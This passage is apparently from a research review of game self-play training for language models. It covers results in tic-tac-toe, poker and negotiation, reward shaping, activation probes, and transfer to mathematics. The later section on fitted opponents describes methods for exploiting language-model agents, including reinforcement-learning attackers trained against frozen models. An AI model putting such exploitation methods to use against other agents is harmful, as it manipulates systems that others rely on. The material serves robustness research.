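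The models' results in games support this explanation. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5 per cent of its tic-tac-toe games, while a program that moved at random won 24.5 per cent. A model that knows the rules and replies correctly should do at least as well as random moves. The next table compares Qwen3-4B-Base with the self-play model and with an ordinary model trained to follow instructions. The last three games in the table were not part of the self-play training.

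| Game | Base model | Instruction-following model | Self-play on three games |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tic-tac-toe | 17.5% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Kuhn poker | 21.5% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| Simple negotiation | 15.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| Snake | 7.8% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Pig Dice | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Truth and Deception | 49.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

The self-play model far outperformed the base model, but most of that advantage disappears against the instruction-following model. It beat the instruction-following model by 2 to 9 percentage points in the three unseen games and did clearly worse in negotiation, even though it had trained on that game.

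A single test opponent can also hide large differences between models. Liu and colleagues trained three more models, each on only one of the games. All three won at least 97 per cent of their Pig Dice games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they played each other, the poker model won 91.7 per cent of its games and the negotiation model won 1.1 per cent.

Liu and colleagues have a reasonable reply to the suggestion that the models merely learned to answer in the required form. They also trained models on the same games against fixed opponents, which should teach that form just as well, but these models improved less on reasoning tests than the self-play model. One of these, trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, won none of its games early on and 62.5 per cent near the end. The self-play model always won about half its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. They interpret this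 as evidence that the first model learned to exploit a static opponent, while the self-play model continued to face a challenge.

The win rates alone can't establish that, because a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against its recent self, and a rising win rate against Gemini could come from better play. The training formula suggests another reason for the smaller gains. A model that loses every game has an average reward of −1, so each new loss gives $A=-1-(-1)=0$, and the model learns nothing from the results until it starts winning or drawing. Self-play avoids this problem because the two sides are always equally matched.

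Liu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematical solutions to see what might carry over from games to mathematics. Late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions. These habits became more common as test scores rose, which is consistent with transfer but doesn't show that the games taught the models the methods they used in mathematics.

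Lyu and colleagues' results warrant similar caution. They report that a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.0 per cent on four general tests after training on mathematics alone, and 57.4 per cent when they added three games and trained on each task in turn. The four scores behind the 42.0 per cent figure average 52.5 per cent, so the gain is about 5 points, not 15. The model had scored 53.4 per cent before any of this training.

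Since a win gives equal credit to good and bad reasoning, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, changed the reward in Liu and colleagues' method. GPT-4 read the model's reasoning in a sample of games and gave each one two scores. The first, $\varphi$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the reasoning would apply outside the game. The second, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning develops from turn to turn. The new training signal is

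$$A' = A\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

If a model wins at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, $\varphi$ may be 0, and the win then contributes nothing to training. The same is true of a loss with equally narrow reasoning. The change therefore weakens the link between training and payoffs. That may be sensible for teaching mathematics, but it gives no particular reason to expect stronger play.

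Feng and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, general reasoning and programming. Their model solved six of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, compared with three for the base model. On another mathematics competition, the base model scored 50 per cent, Liu and colleagues' method 45 per cent and the new method 60 per cent. Liu and colleagues had reported that their method raised the score on the same competition from 42.4 to 61.6 per cent, so these gains seem to depend heavily on how researchers run the training and the tests.

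### Reasoning and surface patterns in tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions, so researchers can check a model's choice in each one. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), Nagar and Tan trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose a legal move or the best move. The rewards depended on the move itself, judged against perfect play, not on who won the game.

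The best model chose a best move in 72.9 per cent of the positions used in training and 71.9 per cent of positions from groups left out of training. Each group contained all the rotations and reflections of one board, so the model could not have memorised the answer from a mirror image. Untrained models did so in at most 8 per cent of positions, even when the researchers forced them to answer in the required format, so learning the format can't explain the improvement.

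But the model's choices depended on how the position looked. Rotating or reflecting a tic-tac-toe board does not change the game, so the model should make the corresponding move on both boards. It did so only about 60 per cent of the time on pairs of boards that each had a single best move. Accuracy fell from 73 to 44 per cent when the prompt showed the board as a grid of characters instead of describing it in words. Replacing X and O with other symbols reduced accuracy less. These failures of context invariance involve only the presentation of the board, not an opponent.

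Nagar and Tan also trained simple classifiers to read facts about the board from the models' activations, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored 1.0 on whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, both before and after reinforcement learning. On the strategic situation, such as whether a player had to block a threat, they scored 0.686 before and 0.684 after. Reinforcement learning made the stage of the game more prominent in the activations but added no detectable information about strategy. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models came to rely more on facts already explicit in the prompt, not on new strategic concepts.

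The conclusion is well supported for the end of the prompt, where the measurements were taken, before the model had written anything. The test would miss a threat that a model worked out while writing its reasoning. The models were also very small. Still, the behaviour on rotated and reflected boards does not depend on where in the network the measurements were taken.

Coherent written reasoning can also hide poor judgement. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to reason consistently, and its predicted action, stated best reply and final choice agreed with one another more than 99 per cent of the time. Yet its predictions of the opponent were less accurate than if it had always given a probability of 50 per cent.

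Nagar and Tan's best model could play whole games, although it had trained only on single positions. The untrained version forfeited 121 of 160 games through illegal or unreadable moves, while the trained one forfeited none of its 154. The trained model drew all 16 games against one of the faster commercial models. In completed games, it chose a best move 77 per cent of the time. At that rate, if mistakes were independent, it would make four best moves in a row only about 35 per cent of the time. It lost 84 games, mostly to stronger models, whereas a perfect player would have lost none.

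### Opponents fitted to a language model

Liu, Lyu, Feng and their colleagues all tested reasoning outside games, and Liu's and Lyu's groups also tested play against opponents not used in training. None of the groups tested whether the finished model could be exploited by training a new opponent to beat it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) fitted opponents to six general-purpose models in a variant of hide-and-seek with uneven payoffs. The models had no special training on the game. For each prompt, the experimenter used half of a model's replies to choose the action that would do best against that model, and the other half to measure what that action earned. The table gives the opponent's gain as a percentage of what it would earn at equilibrium. In the second condition, the models could use a randomising tool.

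| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% |

(The negative figure means the action chosen from the first half of the replies did slightly worse than equilibrium on the second half.) Without the tool, a very simple attack exploited all six models. The tool removed more than half of the opponent's gain in every case, so much of the weakness seems to lie in carrying out a random choice rather than in working out suitable probabilities. General knowledge can help a model choose a sound strategy, but the model may not be able to follow it reliably without assistance.

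The closest thing to an adversarial policy against a game-trained language model comes from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model to earn as much as possible against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, in a game called Trust-and-Split. The attacker did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps its reward rose while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. A similar attack worked against GPT-5 nano.

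They then attacked a model trained on the game with Advantage Alignment, a method intended to make agents cooperate without being exploited. The new attacker could not exploit the model and learned to cooperate instead. The model played roughly tit for tat, cooperating with partners who cooperated and withdrawing when they did not, so cooperation was the attacker's best response.

This is encouraging evidence that game training can make a language model harder to exploit, but the defence works because both players can gain from cooperating. In a two-player zero-sum game, the attacker gains nothing by helping the victim. This was also only one failed attack, and a better-trained attacker might succeed, as happened with AlphaZero.

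Nobody appears to have published the same test for a language model trained to win a zero-sum game, though some of these games are small enough for an exact answer. Kuhn poker has only twelve decision points. Sampling a few hundred replies from a trained model at each one would give good estimates of its action probabilities, and a short calculation would then find the best response to the model and how much that response wins on average.
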